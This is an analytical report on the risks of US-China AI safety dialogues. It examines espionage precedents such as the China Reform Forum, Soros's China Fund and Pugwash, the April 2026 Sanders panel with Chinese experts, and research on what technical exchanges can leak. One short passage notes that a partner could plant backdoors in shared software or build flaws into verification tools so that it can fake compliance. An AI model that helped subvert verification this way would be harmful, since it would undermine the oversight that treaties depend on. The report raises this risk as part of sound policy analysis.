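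The main objection came from Ku (2023), in *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare. Ku accepts that the MSS deeply penetrated meetings between American and Chinese elites, and that Washington kept its policy of engagement for too long. But he doubts that Washington would have acted differently without the MSS, because American companies, academics and officials had their own reasons for wanting contact with China. China's conduct in the early 2000s also fitted the thesis fairly well, since it was not yet pressing its claims in the South China Sea or regularly sending ships around the islands it disputes with Japan. After September 2001, the US government was fighting two wars and was glad to have one fewer problem. Jensen similarly sees little evidence that the outreach produced any concrete policy that favoured China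 to the detriment of the United States or Australia. He adds that the diplomats may have been collecting intelligence on their hosts.

Joske's best example of an effect is the American policy of urging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order, which he told Kuo was partly a response to dealings with the forum. Zoellick (2005) announced the policy as deputy secretary of state in the speech *Whither China*, where he said he had spent "many hours" with Zheng in Beijing and Washington. In remarks on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2019), he recalled that the speech had been a reply to Zheng's article in Foreign Affairs.

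The rest of the speech fits poorly with Joske's account. Zoellick said that many countries hoped for a peaceful rise but "none will bet their future on it". He complained about China's military build-up, its trade surplus and the theft of intellectual property, told Beijing to take some responsibility for the crisis in Sudan, and called one-party politics unsustainable. He accepted Zheng's phrase as a subject for debate and used it as a standard for judging China. He did believe, as the MSS wanted him to, that Chinese leaders had no wish to overturn the international system. But he presented his policy as the next stage of one that seven presidents had followed for about thirty years. China had already joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, two years before Zheng coined his slogan.

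It is also unclear how far the thesis was a deception. Suettinger's *The Rise and Descent of "Peaceful Rise"* (2004) describes an unusually open debate about it in China. President Hu Jintao and Premier Wen Jiabao both used the phrase in December 2003, and the leadership then dropped it, partly because its members disagreed. An idea invented purely for foreigners would not have needed such a debate at home. Glaser and Medeiros, two American specialists, argue that the replacement, "peaceful development", preserved the same strategy of reassurance. However, they also saw the episode as a sign that think tanks and university scholars outside the central bureaucracy were gaining influence over foreign policy. If Joske is right about the forum, the think tank in question belonged to a ministry, and its disguise led two careful scholars to a mistaken conclusion about Chinese politics.

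The best-supported harm in the case is probably that the forum gave foreigners a false picture of who was talking to them, and so of how much liberal opinion there was near the top of the Party. Joske has shown that the operation existed and reached senior people, but not that it changed American policy. It is hard to see what evidence could show that, because the officers were encouraging a belief that their targets already held.

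### George Soros's China Fund

In the 1980s the investor George Soros funded independent cultural and academic projects in communist Hungary, and he hoped to do the same in China. *Underwriting Democracy* (Soros 1991) gives the fullest account. In 1986 his Hungarian foundation invited eighteen Chinese economists to study reform in Hungary and Yugoslavia. Soros then set up the China Fund with Chen Yizi, whose institute advised the reformist premier Zhao Ziyang. Bao Tong, Zhao's secretary, approved the fund immediately.

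Soros had copied the Hungarian arrangement for his Chinese fund, but without much of what had made it work. In Budapest he had bargained for months and threatened to leave before the government agreed to an independent executive director. A respected former political prisoner acted as his personal representative, and both sides could veto grants. The Chinese fund was completely autonomous on paper, but in practice it depended on one faction of the Party.

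That faction's enemies soon used the fund against it, compiling a dossier that named Soros as a CIA agent. A high Party body decided to close the fund and return the money. Zhao rescued it by having Chen resign as co-chairman and handing the fund to the International Cultural Exchange Center, whose chairman was a senior security official. In a later retelling, Financial Advisor's *The AI Threat to Open Societies*, Soros says that his opponents had called in the internal security agency, and that Zhao chose an official from the external one because the two agencies were of equal rank and could not interfere in each other's affairs.

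The MSS therefore seems to have gained control of the fund through an ally's attempt to protect it. Soros, unaware of the manoeuvre, was pleased to see Chen go because he thought Chen had kept too much of the money for his own institute. He began to have doubts when he visited a mobile library paid for by the fund and found uniformed children posing stiffly to demonstrate its use. A Chinese grant recipient later came to see him in New York and told him, at considerable personal risk, who was running the fund. Soros used Zhao's fall from power in May 1989 as an excuse to suspend it. Ku writes that the fund "was not shut down" but co-opted. By Soros's account, it was first taken over and he then suspended it.

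After the Tiananmen massacre, having worked with Soros became dangerous for his Chinese partners. Chen, who had escaped abroad, told Soros that the accusations against Zhao included treason, a capital charge, for allowing the fund to operate. Soros wrote to Deng Xiaoping, denying any link to the CIA and offering to come to China to clear his name. The letter appeared in a widely circulated digest of Party documents, which Soros took to mean that the charge had been dropped. He calls this a relatively happy ending, but Bao Tong spent seven years in prison, although his convictions were for leaking state secrets and counter-revolutionary propaganda. Others associated with the fund had what Soros calls a "black spot" on their records and worked hard to remove it.

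The China Fund suffered from both of the dangers that critics now see in AI exchanges. Security officials took over the foreign project and, as Ku notes, used the name of its founder, George Soros, to make their own front look legitimate. Meanwhile, other officials treated Chinese participants as suspects because of the foreign connection. Soros does not appear to have changed his opinions to suit Beijing, and nearly all the harm fell on Chinese reformers. Years later, in Asia Society's *Why George Soros Considers Himself 'Typhoid Mary' in China*, he said that the authorities watch anyone he helps more closely, so it is better for him to do nothing.

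The evidence for the takeover is fairly strong. Soros had first-hand knowledge of the fund, published his account within two years of its closure, and admits he was naive. Joske reached the same conclusion about the exchange centre by studying the MSS. He told Lee that the vice minister who oversaw the takeover later held an undercover position in the think tank that invited the former Australian prime minister Bob Hawke to China in 1993. The think tank's secretary-general went into business with Hawke, selling foreign companies access to Chinese officials.

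Soros's account of the struggle inside the Party is weaker, because he didn't witness it and learned much of it from Chen, who belonged to the losing side. His later claim that applicants noticed the political police and began to stay away also fits poorly with his own figures. In his letter to Deng, he reported that applications rose from more than 200 in the fund's first year to more than 2,000 in its second, while grants rose from 40 to 209. Either applicants stayed away only towards the end, or those who stayed away were the independent-minded people he most wanted to reach.

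### The Pugwash Conferences

The Pugwash Conferences are the favorite precedent of supporters of scientific dialogue. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two people met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Three came from the Soviet Union. The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan also attended, but China soon withdrew and stayed away until the 1980s.

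The Soviet delegates to Pugwash were clearly not independent. The Soviet Academy of Sciences sent them, and the Party's Central Committee approved the delegations. Alexander Topchiev, a senior official of the Academy, led the group in the early years. Later accounts identify another regular participant, Vladimir Pavlichenko, as a KGB officer. Condemning every exchange that involved state control and an intelligence officer would mean condemning Pugwash.

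Many people in the West condemned the Pugwash conferences. In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a long study describing them as an instrument of Soviet propaganda. Eaton made the charge easier to believe by praising Soviet leaders in public and accepting the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. British officials were also suspicious, but gradually decided that it was better to encourage scientists they trusted to attend. The American group had its own official connections. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

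Historians link the meetings to two treaties, one more strongly than the other. In September 1962, when the superpowers were deadlocked over how to verify a nuclear test ban, American and Soviet scientists at the London conference proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground explosions. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The proposal had clearly passed from a conference to a head of government, but the two sides could not agree on inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests, so the stations were not needed.

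The second treaty, which limited ballistic missile defences in 1972, is the more impressive example. In the mid-1960s Soviet participants generally saw such defences as harmless. American scientists argued that defences would push the other side to build more missiles, both at the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash. Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected the argument when he met President Lyndon Johnson in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista used interviews and Soviet documents in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) to argue that the scientists helped to change the Soviet position. They almost certainly did not do so alone, since missile defence was expensive and worked badly, and the Soviet leadership also had reason to fear an American system.

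This influence was possible only because the Soviet scientists were close enough to their government to carry American arguments to its leaders. The same access let Moscow use the meetings for publicity, which it surely did, so the accusations of 1961 were partly right about the Soviet group. But the accusers were wrong to assume that influence would run only one way.

The evidence on Pugwash is also better than anything available on the Chinese cases. The Soviet Union collapsed, some of its archives opened, Western governments declassified their files, and scholars interviewed participants from both sides. Historians can therefore compare what a delegate said in London with what his superiors had told him to say, which no one can do for the China Reform Forum. Even for Pugwash, it is much easier to document that an idea passed through a meeting than to show that governments would otherwise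 have missed it. Ku raises the same difficulty about Joske. The claim that Pugwash deserves credit for the 1972 treaty should therefore be held to the same standard as the claim that the MSS had some effect on American opinion.

### Why the cases give no rate

Chinese intelligence ran one leading think tank and captured one foreign foundation, but these cases do not show that any new exchange probably has a spy behind it, because they came to light for reasons connected with the intelligence involvement. Joske started with known intelligence officers and looked for the organisations around them. This is a sensible way to find fronts, and he recommends it partly because starting from Chinese people abroad invites racial profiling. But it mostly turns up fronts and does not count the ordinary institutes that hosted foreigners over the same years. Ten fronts among fifty institutes would imply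 a much higher risk than ten among five thousand.

The historical record is biased in both directions. Well-hidden operations never enter it, so the known cases understate how many there were. Researchers also write books about the most dramatic operations, which makes the typical one look more successful than it was. Pugwash is a biased example too, because people remember it for the treaties that followed, and hardly anyone studies the Cold War exchanges that produced little more than a communiqué.

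The cases show that a think tank can deceive experienced diplomats for years about who employs its staff, that formal autonomy may give a foreign funder no protection, and that a Chinese ally's help can make matters worse. They also show that a delegation under state control can still bring home an argument its government doesn't want to hear. Ku advises continuing to meet while applying an "MSS discount" to what most Chinese interlocutors say. This is reasonable for claims about the leadership's intentions, which a visitor cannot check, but makes less sense for claims about how a model behaved in a test, which other researchers can try to reproduce.

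### Intelligence links among today's partners

CICIR, a Beijing think tank involved in the present discussion of AI, has a well-documented link to Chinese intelligence. Concordia AI published its view on the US-China talks. CICIR grew out of a research institute that served the Party's foreign intelligence department before the Ministry of State Security (MSS) existed. Its former president Geng Huichang became a vice minister of state security and then, in 2007, the minister. In 2011 the US government's Open Source Center, which analysed foreign media for the CIA, described CICIR in a profile as affiliated with the MSS. Western scholars who interviewed CICIR staff over many years reached the same view.

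This is strong evidence about the institution because it combines a public career with official and academic research, but it does not show that every CICIR researcher is an intelligence officer. Many publish under their own names and do work familiar to any foreign-policy analyst. Some details may also be out of date. Older accounts place CICIR under a particular numbered bureau, but *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) describes an unprecedented reorganisation of the ministry in 2018.

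American organisations have worked with CICIR anyway. From 2009 it ran a cybersecurity dialogue with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, and in 2011 the two organised war games that officials from both countries attended. This arrangement is less deceptive than the China Reform Forum was, because informed participants know of its intelligence connection and can choose their words with care. It may even be useful because, as an American in the Thailand group said, intelligence channels can carry a visitor's views to Beijing sooner. The people at risk are newcomers, such as AI scientists with no background in Chinese politics, who may take CICIR for an ordinary institute unless the organisers tell them otherwise.

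Nobody appears to have published comparable evidence about Tsinghua's CISS, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI. This is only mildly reassuring for institutes staffed by policy specialists, because a search in 2005 would have found no such evidence about the China Reform Forum either. It is more reassuring for the laboratories, because an intelligence officer can learn to pass as a scholar of foreign affairs but would struggle to fake ten years of published work on machine learning. A real scientist may still have to report on a foreign visitor, and the visitor cannot know whether the scientist wanted to.

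## The April 2026 Senate panel with Chinese AI experts

Senator Bernie Sanders convened a panel at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026, in which two Chinese experts spoke on a public livestream. That makes it far easier to examine than the China Reform Forum, which was founded nearly thirty years before a book exposed it. Pekingnology, a newsletter started by a former Xinhua journalist, published a full transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Critics complained that Sanders had given Beijing a say in American AI policy, and readers can compare that charge with what the guests said.

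Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, was promoting a bill he had proposed five weeks earlier with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed wider rules. The physicist Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who had initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, joined him in person. The event lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The Chinese guests joined online at 7 a.m. on 30 April, their time. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* describes the audience as largely congressional staff and progressive activists.

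### What the audience knew about the guests

Xue Lan leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and chairs the expert committee that advises China's science ministry on governing AI. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and belongs to the same committee. When Sanders introduced them, he listed both men's committee posts, Zeng's seat on a United Nations advisory body and Xue's fellowship at Brookings. He did not mention that Xue is a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Counsellors advise and cannot issue rules, but the premier appoints them. The counsellor system has had a united-front purpose since 1949, because it gives prominent people outside the Party a way to advise the government.

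Viewers therefore knew that both guests advised the Chinese government, though not exactly how closely. Americans who met the China Reform Forum's officers had no comparable information about them. Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) exaggerates the guests' power in its headline, since ministries and the internet regulator write China's binding rules. Zeng overstated the guests' independence. He said that scientists must keep "a very independent role" and offered the four speakers as an example, although two of them sat on a Chinese government committee.

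### What Xue and Zeng said

Zeng said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He said that nobody yet had a practical way to keep such a system safe, and he thought a mathematical guarantee of safety might be impossible. He also said that AI should never control nuclear weapons. His institute had sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human precedent for every one, which is why he called AI "a mirror". Krueger expected superintelligence to leave people powerless or extinct. Zeng politely disagreed, because he thought humans and machines might live together if humans first learned to treat other species better.

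Some of this goes beyond Chinese policy, which favours fast development with safeguards. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had announced in 2025 that it was pursuing superintelligence. Zeng's call to hold back until someone can show that such systems are safe would therefore apply to Chinese companies as much as to American ones such as OpenAI.

Xue kept closer to the government's themes. He called international efforts to govern AI fragmented and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about its risks. He described Chinese regulation as quick, cooperative and sparing with punishment, but admitted that it "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the two countries. He proposed "safe zones" where their scientists could work together on safety standards and protocols, and joint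 help for countries that lack AI. The last proposal matches what Beijing offers developing countries through its own diplomacy.

Xue never said whether AI might wipe out humanity. Sanders asked the other three panellists that question but asked Xue about international cooperation. Broadband Breakfast was therefore wrong to include Xue when it reported that all four panellists found such warnings justified. The only prospect Xue called frightening was a world in which a few countries and companies owned the most powerful tools.

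Neither guest mentioned export controls, chips or data centres, endorsed Sanders's bill, or promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The Western academics made the most drastic demands. Krueger put the risk of extinction or something equally bad above 50 per cent if nobody acted, and said "we absolutely need to stop it".

The critics' best evidence is probably an exchange about children. Sanders asked whether China worried about how social media and AI affect young people. Xue answered that China had rules to keep online information safe for children and for "social safety", and newer rules to ensure it was accurate and true. A host who knew that *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" might have asked who decides what is true. Sanders thanked him and turned to Tegmark. Nobody asked either guest about censorship, surveillance or the Chinese military's use of AI. An American audience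 thus heard a government adviser give a flattering account of Chinese regulation that no one challenged.

### The reaction in Washington

Several of the best-known attacks came before the panel began, so they could only be about who the guests were. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted his on 27 April, according to Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026). In the post, which the online magazine Domino Theory quotes, Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and compared this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president. He added that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

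By the morning of the panel, a clip was circulating in which Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security". Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat*, an aggregator's summary, links the remark to the panel. As chairman, Crawford has access to classified information, so a warning from him might deserve attention even without published proof. But in the remarks quoted by Crooks and Liars (2026), a left-wing site, he cites only Sanders's old trip to the Soviet Union and his supposed love of Chinese communism.

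A Fox News article, also published before the event, collected more careful objections. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated. He said Americans should discuss child safety and lost jobs, but not in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina complained that the relationship was one-sided, because Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus and restricted its founders from leaving China, and now Sanders wanted to give China a seat at the American table. Harrigan is right about the imbalance, since it is hard to imagine two White House advisers questioning Chinese AI policy at a public event in the Great Hall of the People, but it is less clear that the United States should respond by hearing from fewer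 foreigners.

Technology investors also criticised the panel. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll quotes Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence contractor Palantir, who said that China was "desperate to use the left" to hold America back. Stoll also notes that in 2018 Chinese hackers with a reported link to Tsinghua University targeted networks in Alaska during trade talks. That would be a serious reason not to share files with the university, but it matters little for a conversation that anyone could watch.

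After the event, the Washington Post published an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Pekingnology quotes its claim that Xue and Zeng had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". This overstates what they said. Xue listed the UN's scientific panel and its coming dialogue among the efforts that were not working well enough, and Zeng mentioned that he had once briefed the Security Council. Both men may favour a larger UN role, as their government does, but they did not argue for one that evening.

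In *Bernie the Dupe*, a Wall Street Journal opinion newsletter, Butler argues more broadly that the Chinese government is an unreliable partner. Butler says the Soviet Union often broke its arms agreements and that only American strength made it comply. This is a good argument for verifying any treaty and negotiating from a strong position, but a weaker one against the panel, where nobody agreed to anything or had to trust anyone.

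Sanders answered before the event, telling reporters that "if President Trump can sit down with President Xi", then leading scientists from the two countries could sit down as well (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). He said competition did not rule out cooperation to keep AI safe. The comparison is a reply to people who oppose all contact, but Bessent's complaint was narrower. A president negotiates with a rival on his own country's behalf, whereas Sanders offered a rival's advisers an American audience. A better defence is that the audience knew who the advisers were and could discount what they said.

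Responsible Statecraft called Sanders the only prominent politician then urging serious international cooperation on the danger from AI, and Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* treated the panel as a break with both parties. He had some support in the progressive press, with an opinion article in Common Dreams praising his call for dialogue and shared safety standards. Worry about AI itself was also spreading on the right, and Tegmark joked about a "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition", after Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Some Democrats attacked Sanders that spring. Senator Mark Warner called his data-centre moratorium "idiocy", but he was talking about that bill, weeks before the panel. Fox News included the remark in its story on the Chinese guests, which makes opposition to inviting them look more bipartisan than the quotations show.

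### The charge of an influence campaign

The most detailed accusation came on 18 May, in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Its writer, Sam Lyman, called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" and attributed the campaign to Chinese and Russian state media, a network of American nonprofits funded by the Shanghai-based businessman Neville Roy Singham, and foreign billionaires who give to American advocacy groups.

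Many of Lyman's facts are solid, or at least easy to check. Xue and Zeng hold the posts he lists. Zeng wrote in China Daily in 2022 that the world should build "a community with a shared future for mankind", Xi Jinping's slogan, and the state broadcaster CGTN has featured him repeatedly. By Lyman's count, two state newspapers featured Xue at least six times in 2024 and 2025. Chinese outlets tell American readers that data centres are driving up electricity bills, while the Chinese government subsidises power for its own data centres. The New York Times found in 2023 that Singham's groups coordinated with one another and closely followed Chinese government positions. These facts give reason to expect Xue and Zeng to stay close to official policy, and a host could fairly have told the audience about them.

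However, Lyman identifies no payment, instruction or message that connects Singham, the billionaires or a Chinese agency with the decision to hold the panel or the choice of speakers. The funding he traces went to groups that signed a December 2025 letter, with more than 230 signatories, demanding a moratorium on data centres. Sanders introduced his bill 107 days later. Lyman takes this speed as a sign of coordination, although advocacy groups write such letters to get sympathetic legislators to act. The main donors he names are Swiss and British. Near the end he concedes that it is for the authorities to determine whether the three sources formally coordinate, which is hard to reconcile with calling the panel their culmination.

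The rest of Lyman's case depends on matching messages. Chinese media, Singham's groups and Xue, speaking on CGTN, have all criticised American export controls, so Lyman treats the three as parts of one effort. But people can reach the same opinion separately. Jensen Huang, who runs the American chipmaker Nvidia, called the controls a failure in 2025 because they had cost his company sales and encouraged Chinese competitors. The same reasoning would also incriminate Lyman, Bessent's former chief speechwriter, who attacked the panel three weeks after Bessent did and on similar grounds. Xue's interviews do not show that Beijing arranged the panel, any more than this sequence shows that the Treasury ordered Lyman's report.

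Lyman also makes errors on the point most important to his argument. He writes that Xue called export controls "counterproductive" on CGTN and delivered the same position "two months later, on a US Senate platform". But Xue never mentioned the controls at the Capitol, and the interview aired on 20 February 2025, more than fourteen months before the panel. Elsewhere Lyman puts the gap at "less than three months". Both figures would be correct if the interview had aired in February 2026, so he probably misread the year. Xue may not have used the word "counterproductive" either. Lyman first quotes it from CGTN's summary of the interview, and several pages later he attributes it to Xue.

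The mistakes all make the link between state media and the Senate look closer than it was. The remaining facts are that two men who often appear in Chinese state media also appeared on Sanders's panel, and that one of them disputed there that an AI race exists. These facts are far from enough to show covert influence, especially since Sanders proposed his moratorium months before he spoke to either man in public. Letters showing that a Chinese body had suggested the speakers to his office would change this assessment, but nobody has produced any.

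The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes bitcoin, has an interest of its own. It has argued for two years that American leadership in computing infrastructure is essential to national security. Lyman was once policy director of Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company that stands to lose from a freeze on data centres. The institute discloses its position and his career, and its interest does not make it wrong. But that interest helps to explain why a report about data centres features two scholars who did not discuss them.

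Other China specialists doubted the larger thesis. According to Domino Theory, Samm Sacks, who studies technology in US-China relations, told Semafor that Chinese state media were probably exploiting Americans' existing complaints. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought it was bad politics to tell hundreds of millions of people that the Chinese Communist Party had paid for their opinions. Domino Theory also mentions a campaign, linked to executives at OpenAI and Palantir, that pays online influencers to praise AI and stoke fear of China. Any inquiry into who funds the debate about data centres would therefore need to examine both sides.

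### How Tsinghua presented the panel

Xue's institute at Tsinghua University, the Institute for AI International Governance, published its account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), on 6 May. It described the panel as a "joint warning" and a sign of "rare alignment" between scholars of the two countries. But the four speakers had issued no joint text, and Zeng and Krueger had disagreed about where superintelligence would lead. The institute credited Xue with proposing mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, neither of which is in the transcript. It did not mention that he had spoken by video, or that the Treasury secretary had denounced the invitation.

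A week later the institute posted *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), which it called a transcript of Xue's answers but which looks more like his prepared notes. It has him saying that people must learn to "embrace" AI, where at the event he said "cope with". It also has Sanders asking him directly about geopolitical rivalry as an "elephant in the room". The full transcript contains no such question, and Xue raised the subject himself just as Sanders was moving on. The institute's version omits the exchange about children but keeps his admission that Chinese regulation has weaknesses, which suggests that it was not edited as propaganda.

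This is a mild form of legitimation, in which a university uses a Senate setting to make its dean look influential. American universities write much the same about professors who testify in Congress, and the institute did not present the panel as an endorsement of Chinese policy. Pekingnology instead quoted Bessent, Fox News and the Post's editorial, then published the speakers' full remarks so that readers could judge for themselves. Both accounts were in English, so they provide little evidence of what readers of the Chinese press learned.

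### Official talks two weeks later

On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said that the American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent had attacked Sanders's panel seventeen days earlier. In September, he proposed an AI incident alert system during talks that left chip export controls aside, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

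The record doesn't support calling this hypocrisy or crediting Sanders with changing Washington's mind. Sanders said at the panel that a newspaper had reported the week before that AI would be on the summit's agenda, so the plan predated the event. In his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* of 11 May, he welcomed the talks but asked for much more than Bessent offered, including progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence. Bessent could also consistently say that officials should bargain with China over shared dangers and that foreigners should stay out of arguments about American law. Still, safety talks that set chips aside look rather like one of Xue's "safe zones". The administration evidently objected more to who was speaking, and where, than to the idea that the two countries share some safety problems.

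The transcript disproves Lyman's claim about export controls. The panel also shows that an American host may be harmed politically before a Chinese guest has spoken, which fits a 2023 warning that dialogues could discredit participants. Here the harm fell mostly on Sanders, who was used to being called a communist. A young researcher who needed a security clearance might find it much harder to bear. Nobody appears to have surveyed the viewers, so it is unknown whether Xue improved anyone's opinion of Chinese policy. The panel is also a poor guide to closed meetings, because Xue and Zeng knew that reporters and their own government could watch. Private requests and careless remarks about unreleased models are unlikely on a livestream.

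## Analyses of what technical exchanges can leak

A closed meeting between people who build or test AI models offers more chances for a leak than a livestreamed panel. Capability diffusion would occur if an American engineer explained a training technique and a Chinese engineer used it to build a better model. Unintended capabilities disclosure would occur if someone accidentally revealed that an unreleased model can break into corporate networks unaided. The disclosure could do harm even if the listener learned nothing about how to build such a model.

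Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) name three harms of capability diffusion in *International AI safety dialogues*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. First, employers who fear diffusion may refuse to let their staff attend. Second, it may speed up progress at the frontier, leaving less time to prepare for very powerful systems. Third, it may spread know-how to more developers, making safety measures harder to agree on and increasing the chance that some developer is reckless or malicious. Fear of leaks can undermine a dialogue even if nothing has ever leaked. A government would probably add another harm, that a rival catches up.

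The paper nevertheless warns against overstating the risk. Researchers who want to share an insight can publish it or present it at a conference, and those who want to keep it secret will presumably do so at a dialogue too, especially one with Chinese participants. This argument is good for deliberate sharing but weaker for accidental disclosure. It also depends on how much of the field's knowledge is public. If a company keeps its best methods secret, nobody can learn them at a conference, so a careless remark over dinner matters more.

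*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams 2024), a second IAPS paper, gives a fuller account of unintended capabilities disclosure. "Unintended" here means unintended by the government, so the term covers a scientist who deliberately reveals a secret to build trust. A rival could use the information to prepare a defence, target a weakness or act more boldly because it no longer has to guess. People can also disclose information through what they emphasise, which a rule against sharing secrets does little to prevent. If American participants keep returning to AI-designed bioweapons, their counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an American model has shown some skill at designing them.

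Disclosure might also affect how recklessly countries race to build powerful AI, but theorists disagree about whether it would make them more or less reckless. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Governments have also sometimes calmed a rivalry by deliberately revealing their strength. Guest and Williams therefore think national security is a firmer reason to worry about such leaks than racing is.

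### Four areas of safety research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assessed four kinds of safety research for the same four risks. Joint work could (1) make AI more capable everywhere, (2) help a rival catch up, (3) expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure, or (4) give a malicious partner an opening, for example to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into shared software. They separate the first two risks because these trouble different governments. A country that wants a new capability for itself alone will object to general progress even if everyone gains equally, while a country in the lead will object to anything that shrinks its lead, even if the frontier does not move.

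Verification mechanisms check claims that someone has made about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. A verifier checks a developer's statement that a model learned from a named dataset, rather than investigating what data went into it. Because the developer has already made the claim, confirming it does not make any model more capable and reveals little to a rival. This has been compared to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

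Some technical exchanges carry more risk. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, can uncover properties that the system's developers had not noticed. Checks built into chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips, and an inspector who comes to count a data centre's processors may also see how its owners guard it. A partner might also build a flaw into the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

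Most of these problems arise when inspectors use a verification system rather than when scientists design it. Two teams can use invented data and old hardware to work out how to check a training run. Enforcing a treaty would require giving the other side's inspectors access to real systems, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors as a central obstacle to many forms of verification. The favourable judgement on verification therefore applies more to joint research than to the treaty that the research is meant to make possible.

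Protocols are written procedures and shared definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident or how a company should decide that a model is too dangerous to release. The partners write down what they already know, so they need to share little new information. Protocols can also specify results without describing methods. For example, a security standard can require companies to prevent the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without revealing how any company does so. Joint reviews of published research, such as the International AI Safety Report, carry similarly little risk.

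The main danger with protocols is political, because states and companies try to write standards that favour themselves. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union and then enforced them on foreign companies in China, though they consider this an exception. Even so, it suggests that a dialogue's legitimation risk can rise as its leakage risk falls. A joint declaration on red lines reveals almost nothing technical, but a government can display it publicly. Participants in an unpublicised workshop on chip security have more secrets they could reveal, although the workshop produces nothing that propagandists can use.

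Shared infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that researchers need for safety work, is risky mainly because people can use it for other things. Someone could use a computing cluster built for safety experiments to train a harmful model, and a partner could tamper with the cluster. General research software might speed up ordinary AI development, though probably not by much, since plenty already exists. Shared machines also make it easier for each side to notice what the other is doing on them, which is an advantage. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in general testing software such as Inspect, which the British safety institute developed.

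Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Measuring a model does not improve it, but the techniques testers use to bring out its best performance are useful to anyone. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Testers use this instruction, and some developers have built it into their products. A good test also lets a developer who wants a dangerous capability measure progress towards it. Tests for false or biased answers and basic research on whether tests are reliable avoid most of these problems.

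Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate in, but they do not say that rivals should avoid the other two. These areas are easier because the partners can work mostly from information that both already have. That is a much better guide to which projects are easier than the word "safety" in a project's title. They did not weigh the benefits of each area, which might change the order. For example, a joint evaluation could reveal that a model is dangerous, which an agreed definition of an incident cannot do.

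### Topics for an agenda

Guest and Williams give organisers of Track 2 talks a list of safer topics. They apply nearly the same test to each, asking whether people can discuss it usefully without non-public technical details or non-public facts about what their side's models can do. The topics that pass include comparisons of national regulations, what developers should do before releasing a model, red lines, new international institutions, and published research on how AI accidents might happen. Participants can also discuss how to keep dangerous AI from third parties such as terrorists, as long as nobody explains how to get around existing protections.

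Their list includes some technical work. Research on multi-agent safety tries to prevent harm from AI systems interacting with one another, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 "flash crash". Research on power aversion tries to stop systems from acquiring money or influence that their tasks don't require. Anomaly detection spots unusual behaviour. Guest and Williams chose these areas because progress in them is unlikely to make a model more useful. They would be more careful with methods for improving human feedback during training, which make models both safer and more capable.

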